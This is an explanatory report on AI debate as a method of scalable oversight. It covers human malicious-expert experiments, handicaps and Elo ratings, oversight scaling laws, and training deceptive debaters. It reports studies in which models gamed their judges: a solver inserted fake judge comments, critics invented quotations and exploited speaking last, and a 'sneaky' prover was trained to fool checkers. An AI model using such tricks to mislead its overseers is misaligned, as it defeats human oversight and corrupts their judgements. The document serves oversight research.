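People who design a set of rules may be bad at breaking them, since they tend to look for the problems they had in mind when they wrote the rules. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Barnes asked for outsiders to play the malicious expert against trained honest experts. She was looking for people who

- understood physics well enough for the harder problems in *Thinking Physics*, plus a few puzzles in probability and statistics,
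- were very good at argument and deception,
- believed that there was a dishonest strategy that should win, and
- would be ruthless in the debates but cooperative in working out the rules of the test.

The third requirement is unusual and sensible, because someone who already suspects a weakness is more likely to find one than someone paid to play a role. So that a dishonest win would be evidence of a weakness, OpenAI also recruited people to train as honest experts. It offered them $30 an hour and ideally wanted them to work at least five hours a week for at least two months. The judges were selected from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online work, and had five minutes to judge the final round.

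The prediction under test was that the honest expert should win if they understood why the answer was good and had practised the honest strategy a little. Barnes planned a pilot with a few outsiders, which she expected to reveal faults in the experiment unrelated to debate itself. If the rules still worked after the pilot, she would probably involve more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

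The main finding that Barnes and Christiano reported from the human debates was the problem of obfuscated arguments. This finding describes a tactic but does not measure how often determined outsiders could beat the trained honest experts. A low win rate for the outsiders would have been useful evidence about people with these skills and a few weeks to prepare, but a malicious AI system might have far more skill and preparation time.

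### People as stand-ins for AI models

OpenAI used people as debaters because AI models could not yet hold such debates. Irving and Askell had argued for this approach in 2019. Whether debate works depends partly on machine learning and partly on human judges, and researchers could study the judges without waiting for better models. They could replace the two AI debaters with people and run a social science experiment. Irving and Askell expected the results to remain useful even if developers later trained their models differently, because new algorithms would not change how people judge.

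The main weakness of this plan is that people may be poor liars, as Christiano also feared. Specialists are a particular problem because they know enough to debate their subject but may have spent their careers trying to be right and never have built a coherent misleading story. If only the malicious side argues badly, the honest side wins and the experimenters draw the wrong conclusion.

Irving and Askell built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each player. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could also identify the honest player by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because a person inventing a cat struggles to keep up with a person describing a real dog. An AI model might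 invent details as fast as it describes real ones, so an honest win of this kind is weak evidence about debates between AI models.

Stronger debaters may also improve or worsen the result, depending on the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, though they call this only an intuition. Better debaters would help a judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out, but they would more easily mislead a judge who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias. If they are right, debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. Weak debaters might then make a judge below the threshold look acceptable because they don't exploit the judge's faults.

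For these reasons, Irving and Askell worry mainly about experiments that wrongly suggest a method works. They trust negative results more because they expect the problem to get harder as AI systems improve, so a method that already fails with people is unlikely to work with stronger systems. They also expect comparisons to generalise better than absolute figures. If one set of rules beats another in experiments with people, it may still do so with stronger debaters, even if the 90% accuracy measured with people does not hold.

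### AI models that persuade better than experts

The limits of human stand-ins matter more now that AI models can outperform people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models and humans as they tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

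In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the positions, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000 on top of their other pay.

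| Persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Human debaters still trailed the AI models after coaching. Forty-three of them returned to spend about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, study which of their conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose by one point, which could be chance (p = 0.20), and the AI models remained 4.1 points ahead in the second experiment. Even the highest estimate for any individual in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models.

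In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, the AI models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation.

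The AI models argued for policy positions, which have no correct answer to score against, or for giving to a charity, so they were not defending answers known to be false. There was also no opposing expert, which makes the setup closer to consultancy than debate, and people were not trying to work out who was honest. The results therefore cannot tell us how often an AI model would win as a malicious expert, but they do show that the best human persuaders may be too weak to stand in for one, even after several hours of coaching.

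AI models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when they could write freely. The number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness between the groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also bad at noticing errors. Their impression that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). These are correlations, and the first two compare only 13 groups, but they suggest that a consultant could gain by adding false claims as readily as true ones. An opponent in a debate could expose a false claim but would struggle to expose 37 in a short reply.

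Hackenburg and colleagues also limited some AI models to human speed and length, with about 55 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Many debate experiments already limit how much each expert can write, so human players may be better stand-ins for AI models there than the overall results suggest. But the restriction only removes the advantage of volume. The models followed general instructions to persuade with information, and nobody had trained them to find the arguments that a particular judge gets wrong.

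## Handicaps that stand in for a stronger malicious expert

If people cannot argue as well as a powerful AI system, experimenters can keep the human players and add a handicap, which is a rule that makes the malicious expert's task easier. If judges still pick the honest answer, they might also pick it when a more skilled malicious expert argues under ordinary rules.

Go players have long used handicaps, in which the weaker player puts a few extra stones on the board before the game starts to even the game. Between two average players, the same head start could stand in for skill, because the one with three extra stones may win about as often as a much stronger player would from an empty board. But that player still makes average moves, so an opponent who learns to win against the head start has not faced the moves a strong player would make.

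In stating its aim, Ought described a malicious expert who "is very strong or has a lot of advantages". This wording suggests that enough of either skill or advantages could make up for a lack of the other.

### Which side a handicap favours

To imitate a stronger malicious expert, an experimenter has to help that expert, or hinder the honest expert or the judge. Handicapping the malicious expert, for example with fewer words or less time, has the opposite effect, so an honest win is then weaker evidence that the judge could pick the honest answer against a stronger one.

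| Change to the rules | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| The malicious expert has a week to prepare and the honest expert an hour | Malicious expert |
| The judge may ask two questions instead of six | Usually the malicious expert |
| The honest answer wins only if the judge is at least 90% sure of it | Malicious expert |
| The malicious expert may write 50 words and the honest expert 200 | Honest expert |
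| The honest expert can read the malicious expert's notes | Honest expert |

Only the first three can stand in for a stronger malicious expert. Ought called its judge "handicapped", but the 650-character limit created the capability gap in the first place. To measure the limit's effect as a handicap, an experimenter would have to compare it with a looser one, such as 2,000 characters.

Some rule changes can help both honest and dishonest experts. Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* discusses one team that proposes a plan and another that criticises it. If the critics know everything the proposers know and can follow their thinking, the proposers will struggle to mislead anyone. But critics who are much cleverer than the proposers may find some fault with any plan. Allowing the proposers several rebuttals and requiring the critics to find significant flaws protect an honest proposer from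 petty objections, but also help a dishonest one explain away a real flaw.

Paul Christiano described a test with the opposite emphasis in October 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. The judge would be a clever outsider trained to judge debates between specialists. Christiano wanted to know whether debate leads to the truth "under the best possible conditions", since most real debates suffer from short time limits and judges with bad incentives. It makes sense to run this test first, because there is little point in adding handicaps unless the honest answer wins under the most favourable rules. Handicaps can then show how much it depends on those rules.

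### Time, information and the last word

Giving a malicious human expert extra time and space can partly imitate the speed and volume that gave Hackenburg and colleagues' AI models their lead over coached debaters. With a week to prepare, for example, the expert can try several arguments on friends and keep the one that fools most of them. But even with unlimited time, people might still write less persuasive arguments than the models.

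An experimenter can also give only the malicious expert extra information, such as the honest expert's draft or a list of the judge's past mistakes. An AI model could learn a judge's weaknesses by arguing before the same judge thousands of times, and the list can give a human expert some of that knowledge.

Another advantage is choosing what to argue about. When Ought was still using subquestions to produce answers, it considered letting experts summarise most of a tree of work. Adversaries would choose which parts people had to work through in full, and would win if they found one where splitting up the task failed. Ought later made a rule that the experts explore only one path, which can also help a malicious expert who has planted several false subanswers.

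Speaking last can be a much bigger advantage than it seems. In the holiday debate from Irving and colleagues, the judge switches between Bali and Alaska with each new statement, so whoever speaks last wins. Always giving the malicious expert the last word could therefore decide the debate, however good the honest expert's earlier statements were.

### A weaker or outnumbered honest expert

Experimenters can also weaken the honest side, for example by having an honest student debate a malicious professor. This widens the skill gap without requiring a better liar, but the student must still be able to criticise the professor's argument. On AXRP (2021), Barnes said that a debater's win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent plays reasonably and raises all the relevant criticisms. If the student doesn't understand the argument well enough to do that, the professor's win shows only that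 the student was not qualified for the role.

In another version, the honest expert is outnumbered. *Lying to chess players for alignment* (Zane, 2023) follows a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. A weak chess player gets advice from three much stronger players, one of whom tries to help while the other two try to make the weak player lose. The opponent is better than the weak player but worse than the advisers, so a player who could identify the honest adviser would have a good chance of winning. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong later played such games under the name "Deception Chess".

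Having two liars is a handicap because the player cannot simply follow the majority. The liars can also support each other's false explanations, or pretend to disagree so that they don't look like a team. A liar can earn trust by giving good advice for twenty moves, then suggest one bad move at a point where it can lose the game.

Chess suits this kind of test because each game has an undisputed result, and a chess program can check each piece of advice afterwards. But a few games cannot show how often players succeed, and a win is hard to interpret unless we know how the player would have done without advice.

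### Fewer questions for the judge

Limiting the judge's questions leaves the malicious expert with fewer lies to keep consistent. In OpenAI's cat-or-dog game, where players choose and upload the picture themselves (The Next Web, 2018), the judge could expose a human liar by demanding many details quickly.

Limiting the judge's requests is fair to the liar because it removes a test that works on people but might not work on an AI model. This handicap is easier to justify than an arbitrary advantage, because the experimenter knows which difference between people and AI models it should correct. A two-question limit in a physics debate lacks that justification, because it makes the judge's task harder in one way, while a stronger opponent might make it harder in another.

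Rules can also create a handicap by accident. When OpenAI used an image classifier as the judge, players could reveal only non-black pixels. OpenAI suggested that this may have made it easier to pass another digit off as an 8, because the honest player couldn't show a black spot where an 8 would be white.

### A lower bar for a dishonest win

The experimenter can leave the debate unchanged and count more results as wins for the malicious expert. For example, three judges could read the same transcript, with the malicious expert winning if any of them picks the wrong answer. If each judge is right 90% of the time and the judges make mistakes independently, the honest expert wins about 73% of the time (0.9³).

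This rule is easy to apply to past debates, and it shows whether honest wins were secure or depended on which judge happened to be present. But it doesn't give the malicious expert any new ideas, so if all three judges see through the argument, the result stays the same.

### Converting a handicap into rating points

To say how much extra skill a handicap stands for, experimenters need a common scale. Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, who developed them for chess, provide one. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If the honest expert's rating is d points higher than the malicious expert's, the predicted chance of an honest win is

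p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes nothing.

| Honest expert's lead | Predicted honest wins |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Solving the formula for d gives d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). An honest win rate of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 382 points, and a rate of 76% to about 200 points. A handicap that lowers the honest win rate from 90% to 76% therefore reduces the lead by about 180 points.

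The argument from a handicap to a stronger opponent then goes as follows:

1. Under ordinary rules, the honest expert wins 90% of debates.
2. With the handicap, the same honest expert wins 76% against the same opponent.
3. The handicap is therefore worth about 180 points to the malicious expert.
4. A malicious expert rated 180 points higher would do equally well without the handicap.
5. Against that opponent, the honest expert would still win about 76% of debates under ordinary rules.

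The first two steps are measurements and the third is arithmetic. The fourth assumes that extra skill has the same effect as an easier task, so that strength is a single quantity. Without that assumption, the experiment shows only how the original players perform under different rules.

Measuring the win rates precisely takes many debates. If the two win rates come from 100 debates each, the 95% confidence interval for the handicap's value runs from about 40 to 320 points. With 1,000 debates each, it narrows to roughly 140 to 225. These intervals account for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that the fourth step is wrong.

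Experimenters can test that step within the range of human skill. They could give a novice a handicap worth 180 points, find a malicious player whose record puts them 180 points above the novice, and see whether the two win equally often against the same honest expert. If they do, the handicap is a reasonable stand-in for that difference in skill. But it may not be for an AI model far more skilled than anyone in the test.

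Ratings would also help interpret Deception Chess. Suppose the weak player is rated 200 points below the opponent, and each adviser 200 points above the opponent. The weak player alone would score about 24%, counting a draw as half a win, and an adviser playing in the weak player's place would score about 76%. If the player scores 40% with all three advisers, they have improved by about 130 points out of a possible 400. A score below 24% would mean the player would have done better without advice.

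### What a win rate leaves out

One judge can be much easier for a malicious expert to exploit than another with the same accuracy. In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said a judge who made random mistakes 40% of the time would be "totally fine", because such mistakes average out. He worried more about systematic mistakes on particular kinds of question.

One judge might have a 40% chance of error in every debate, whatever the experts do, while another is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Both are 60% accurate, which corresponds to an honest lead of about 70 Elo points. Choosing the question or the argument doesn't help a malicious expert against the first judge, but an expert who can choose the question can win every time against the second by picking one that judge gets wrong.

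A handicap can lower two judges' accuracy by the same amount for different reasons. A tighter time limit may make one judge more careless on every question, while the other may start getting one class of questions wrong every time. Experimenters therefore need to compare results on individual questions, as well as overall win rates, before and after the handicap.

### When strength is more than one quantity

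Some results fit no set of Elo ratings. Suppose player A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and C beats A 76% of the time. A would have to be rated 200 points above B, B 200 above C, and C 200 above A, which is impossible. This can happen when players have different styles, as in rock, paper, scissors, where no choice beats both of the others.

In debate, the more serious problem is an argument that weaker players would not find. In the earlier example of malicious strategies A, B and C, suppose the human players know only A and B, and a handicap lowers judge accuracy from 95% to 86% against A and from 90% to 76% against B. The experimenter may conclude that the honest answer is safe against an opponent 180 points stronger. But if that opponent finds C, judge accuracy falls to 40% even without a handicap. A fall from 90% to 40% is equivalent to about 450 points, far more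 than the 180 points the handicap represented.

In a 2018 interview, Rob Wiblin asked Christiano whether a deceiver has an advantage because it can choose from a wider range of claims. Christiano agreed that, knowing nothing else about the subject, one would expect answers to win because of some property other than truth, such as how nice they sound. He was still fairly optimistic that a careful judge could favour the truth. But if there are many possible false claims, a more capable opponent may be able to search more of them and find unfamiliar ones, as well as make familiar ones sound better.

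AI systems' abilities are also uneven. Christiano pointed out that a system may understand one subject far better than people do but be worse at many other things. In his example, a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a human. A rating for one game may therefore be a poor measure of skill in another. Even within debate, a model could be average at explaining physics but exceptionally good at guessing which objections a judge will overlook.

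The problem also arises outside debate. In the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano discussed tests in which an adversary looks for situations where an AI system would fail. He called it a fundamental limitation that "adversaries aren't going to think of everything". A handicap makes it easier for an adversary to succeed with the ideas they have, but may not give them new ones.

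More preparation time, more people on the malicious side, and a list of the judge's past mistakes all help the malicious expert search for new arguments. Letting the judge ask fewer questions or lowering the bar for a dishonest win mainly makes existing arguments more effective. Two handicaps can therefore provide different evidence even if each is worth 180 points. For example, an honest win against ten malicious players who searched together for a month covers more strategies than an honest win against one player whose judge was in a hurry.

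### When a handicap is too severe

A handicap can also take away the honest expert's only way to win. Irving and colleagues point out that two players can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody may reveal the coin. If a rule bans the decisive evidence, the judge can only guess, so a dishonest win shows nothing about games that allow that evidence.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a limit on length can have the same effect. Suppose the malicious player gives a false figure for the number of primes in a range of about a billion numbers:

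1. The malicious player must also say how many of the primes are in each half of the range.
2. The two figures must add up to the total, so at least one of them is false.
3. The honest player points to a half with a false figure, and the players divide that half in the same way.
4. After about 30 divisions, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

If the rules stop the game after 15 divisions, the disputed range still contains about 33,000 numbers, so a judge who can check only one number can't tell whose figure is right. The malicious player may win, but only because the rules ended the game before the honest player could expose the lie.

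The judge's ability may matter in a similar way. Christiano said in 2018 that if the judge is weak enough, there is no reason for the honest player to have an advantage. He hoped that above some level of ability, longer debates would lead to more accurate verdicts, but he did not know whether such a level exists or whether people reach it. If it exists, a small extra restriction could push a judge below it. For example, reducing the number of questions from six to four might have almost no effect, while reducing it from four to three might make the judge's verdicts little better than guesses. Adding up the rating values of several small handicaps would not predict this drop.

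Experimenters can look for such a point by increasing the handicap gradually. After each loss, they can show the honest expert the malicious argument and ask for the best reply that fits within the rules. If that reply fails but a longer one convinces new judges, the limit was probably too tight. If both replies fail, the argument may be dangerous under ordinary rules too.

When the honest expert wins under a handicap, that is some evidence that it has more skill than it needs under ordinary rules. A dishonest win may reveal an argument worth trying again, but it counts against the claim only if the argument keeps winning under ordinary rules.

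### Ratings for weaker overseers

Experimenters can also vary the skill gap directly by pairing AI models of different strengths. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system. They studied four such games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden vulnerabilities in code, and a war game.

Each player received an Elo rating for each game, and these ratings were fitted against the players' general capability. The fitted line is flat at the bottom, where models are too weak to play the game properly, and at the top, where extra general capability no longer helps. In between, the slope shows how much general capability matters in that game. If the slope is shallow, a large difference in capability may produce only a small difference in results.

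Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in steps, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the war game. All four estimates were lower for stronger systems.

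Debate did best, but 51.7% is well below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. The figure is also an estimate from fitted curves, so it depends on an assumption like the one behind handicaps, that a player's position on a scale predicts its future results. If stronger models use a kind of argument that none of the tested models used, the trend could change sharply outside the tested range.

Experimenters can rely less on such predictions by keeping each step between models small. In the training method that Christiano described in 2018, several copies of the current AI model work as a team to judge the next version, which is only slightly more capable than each of them. A handicap would then have to cover only a small difference in skill, and experimenters could check it against the next model soon afterwards. But if each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 steps in a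 chain succeed only about 61% of the time. A new kind of argument could also appear from one model to the next, even if their ratings are almost the same.

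## Using optimised AI models as the malicious expert

Experimenters can use an AI model to search for new arguments for the malicious expert, which a handicap may not provide. The model writes arguments for a wrong answer, a judge rates them, and the experimenters either keep the most convincing ones or train the model to write more like them. Nobody has to think of the winning argument in advance or understand why it works. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this selection or training has pushed a model's arguments towards convincing the judge.

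The search usually relies on an AI judge, because people could not rate so many arguments. It may therefore find arguments that fool only that judge.

### Best-of-N selection

The simplest search is best-of-N selection, which leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. The model writes N different arguments for its assigned answer.
2. A judge model reads each one and estimates how convincing it is.
3. A program keeps the argument with the highest estimate and discards the rest.
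4. In the next round, the model reads the debate so far and the process starts again.

A standard formula limits how far this can move the model from its ordinary behaviour. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each argument that the selection lets through, it takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the argument has become, and then averages these logarithms. The result is in units called nats, and zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-N it is at most

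ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula above comes from ranking everything the model might write from least to most convincing. If an argument's position in this ranking is u, from 0 to 1, selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). The formula is the average logarithm of this factor. It is an upper limit because ties and duplicates waste some of the N attempts.

For N = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. A typical selected argument is then about six times as likely to appear as before (e^1.8 ≈ 6). Even the most convincing argument becomes at most 16 times as likely, because the model has only 16 chances to write it. With 1,024 attempts, the limit rises to only 5.9 nats.

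Best-of-N is good at finding the better versions of what a model already tends to write, but it may miss strategies that nobody has thought of. Suppose an argument would fool the judge every time, but the model writes it only once in 10,000 attempts. If the argument can appear in only one round, best-of-16 would use it in at most 16 debates out of 10,000, and judge accuracy would hardly change.

### More persuasive experts: Khan et al. (2024)

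The first large test of this method in debate used models that are now several generations old. In Khan and colleagues' debates about science-fiction stories that the judge could not see, the strongest expert was GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16. The model that rated the arguments could not see the story either, so the selection favoured arguments that would convince a judge who had not read it.

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
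|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as the experts become more persuasive. They made 20 experts from four language models by varying N and sometimes having another model criticise a draft before revision. The experts debated one another in a tournament, swapping sides on each question because some answers are easier to defend. An expert counted as more persuasive if the judge picked its answer more often, a measure that doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

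The experimenters then converted the wins into separate Elo ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, judge accuracy also rose with the model's rating. In consultancy, more persuasive experts made the judge less accurate, because selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

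The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts in the final test. They did equally well whether or not they could question the experts. In debates where they could not, the judges were right 94% of the time on the 65% of questions that remained after excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence. When judges made mistakes in debates, it was usually because the honest expert argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations. A better honest expert might therefore have done better against the same malicious expert.

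The link between persuasion and truth may depend on verified quotations, which favour the honest expert. More persuasive experts used more of these quotations, and judges were less accurate when the experts could not use the quotation system. Where nobody can verify evidence, the same search might select for a confident tone instead.

### Self-play training

Reinforcement learning can apply much more optimisation pressure. In self-play, two copies of a model debate, the judge's verdict determines their rewards, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded arguments more likely. The updated model then debates a copy of itself, and repeating this can turn an argument that the model almost never wrote into its usual one. What the model learns on one question also carries over to others, so if a trick works on the judge whatever the question, the model will come to use it widely.

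Anthropic (2023), in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described an early attempt in which the judge was trained too. It found no significant gain in accuracy, according to Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, who reported the first such gain. They worked with Llama 3 8B, a small model, and hidden stories from QuALITY:

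1. The model first learned to debate by imitating transcripts of earlier debates.
2. It then debated a copy of itself, writing two versions of each speech for one side.
3. The program played out the debate after each version, and the judge said how confident it was in that side's answer at the end.
4. Training made the version that led to higher confidence more likely.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge. Without that training, the model agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They suspected that the same tendency to agree had made consultancy look worse than it should in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

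In a tournament between versions from different stages of training, the debating model's win rate rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy in debates between identical copies rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant also made it more convincing but didn't improve judge accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues then gave the judge more help in consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over all stages of training:

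| Format | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from hearing a case for both answers. Replying to the opponent added at most two points, and debates in which each side spoke only once were just as accurate. Irving and colleagues had expected the honest side to win by exposing flaws, so these results support debate but not their explanation of why it works. Elasky and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that removing the rebuttals did not measurably affect the judge on programming problems and puzzles.

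Having an opponent did affect what the model learned. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the untrained one, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that figure is uncertain. The debaters that convinced the training judge also convinced GPT-4o, which they had not trained against (the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the training judge.

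### Training the liar separately

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models specifically to deceive. A smaller model, the verifier, judges solutions to school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns them for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The verifier then trains on their solutions, and the provers train against the new verifier.

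Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People with limited time also checked some of the solutions, and they got better at judging the helpful prover's but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The verifier could adapt to each new generation of false solutions, but the people received no such training.

This experiment shows that a model rewarded only for successful deception can become better at deceiving people, even when it trains against a small AI model. It isn't a debate, since nobody points out the flaw to the person checking. It is also old, and later models can write far harder mathematics than the ones it used.

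### Improving both experts or only the malicious one

When experimenters report that judge accuracy rises with the experts' skill, they have usually improved both experts together. A made-up example shows how this can hide a stronger liar. Suppose the honest expert starts with a lead of 200 Elo points, and training adds 150 points to the honest expert and 80 to the malicious one:

| | Malicious expert before training | Malicious expert after training |
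|---|---|---|
| Honest expert before training | 76% | 67% |
| Honest expert after training | 88% | 83% |

In debates between equally trained copies of a model, the judge's accuracy would rise from 76% to 83%, but if only the malicious expert were trained, it would fall from 76% to 67%. Both results are correct. The first shows what would happen if a developer trained a model to argue both sides. The second is closer to the claim under test, that one honest strategy h must hold up against every m.

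Training the malicious expert m against a fixed honest expert h is a direct way to look for a strategy that defeats h. If training finds one, the next step is to train the honest expert against it, since a different h might still win. Experimenters can repeat this until one side stops improving, but they will have explored only the strategies that training could reach.

Another weakness of self-play is that two copies of a model share the same blind spots. If the malicious copy doesn't know it could exploit a flaw, the honest copy may overlook that flaw too, though a different model might find it.

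In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to vary the selection pressure on each side separately. One model, the proposer, wrote 50 solutions to each problem. A critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and in some runs the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge rated every combination. The experimenters could then calculate which solution would win with any amount of selection on either side, without running new debates. With rebuttals, each problem took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

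The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic on 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Without a critic, programs selected for the judge's approval were less likely to be correct, though the judge approved of them more often. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced or removed the damage on programming and formal proofs.

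Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference, but the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The critic also had no private space to reason, so it often raised several mistaken objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious. Arcadia Alignment adds that best-of-N picks the winner on each question separately, while a model trained with reinforcement learning might learn tricks that work on the judge for every question.

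### Trained debaters in 2026

Such tricks did appear in 2026, when Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics. One copy of the model wrote solutions, and its reward was the share of a weaker judge's eight votes it won. In the debate version, another copy criticised the solution and received the remaining share as its reward.

Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. It added comments to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did later. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the solution. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

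With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

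The critic in this experiment received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. No model was assigned the role of malicious expert, but the critic was in that position when the solution was correct. It learned to complain about ambiguous wording, although this rarely won over a majority of the judge's votes. When the experimenters deliberately weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim errors that weren't there, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this judge more reliable.

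Critics had even more success in another training experiment from 2026, with a small Llama model as the judge. They learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In four-turn debates, a critic would first agree that the solution was correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The experimenters blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic for always attacking and let it speak last. Changing those rules might stop this strategy, but the experiment shows that optimisation can make a malicious argument succeed more often even with an opponent present.

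### Exact play on images

A language model can make too many different arguments for anyone to search them all. Experiments with pictures avoid this problem by replacing arguments with a small number of possible moves. In a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two experts saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other a false one.

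Each expert chose its pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. With four, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 48.2%. But Irving and colleagues did not test whether a single expert choosing all the pixels would have worked as well.

A more thorough version, posted on an online forum in 2026, made this comparison. It used three collections of pictures (digits, clothes and objects) and a modified copy of each that made simple clues useless. Each picture was divided into 36 square cells, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, one expert claimed what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In debate, the first expert made the claim and the two experts then took turns choosing cells, with the second trying to lower the judge's confidence in it.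 The experimenters measured how often the claim was correct.

To vary the optimisation pressure, they used quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the possible moves by how well they should work and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it picks at random from all the moves. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the best one. No move becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be at random, a limit similar to the factor of N in best-of-N selection.

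When the judge had learned only from random cells, stronger optimisation reduced the share of correct announcements in consultancy on all six sets of pictures, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. This happened because the consultant increasingly found rare combinations of cells that misled the judge. In debate, accuracy stayed roughly flat, and at full optimisation it was between 4.8 and 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

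But debate barely beat a much simpler method that needs no skilled experts. This method, an ensemble, averages the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, like a vote among copies of the judge that each see different cells. Debate between equally strong experts beat the ensemble by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The second expert seems mainly to have stopped the first from exploiting the judge's mistakes, and to have added little that the judge could not have worked out from random evidence.

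The experimenters also trained judges on cells that the experts had chosen, so that the judges could learn how experts select evidence. With these judges, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. When the judge could see the announcement, consultancy reached 94.4% on the digits and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. The trained judge mostly believed the first expert but had learned to penalise it when the cells revealed a lie.

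The result may depend on the use of pictures. Random cells usually point to the right category, so the ensemble is hard to beat, but random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot. The judges were also very small. Still, the experiment shows why debate beating consultancy with an untrained judge is not enough to prove that debate draws out the experts' knowledge.

### When judge accuracy is the wrong measure

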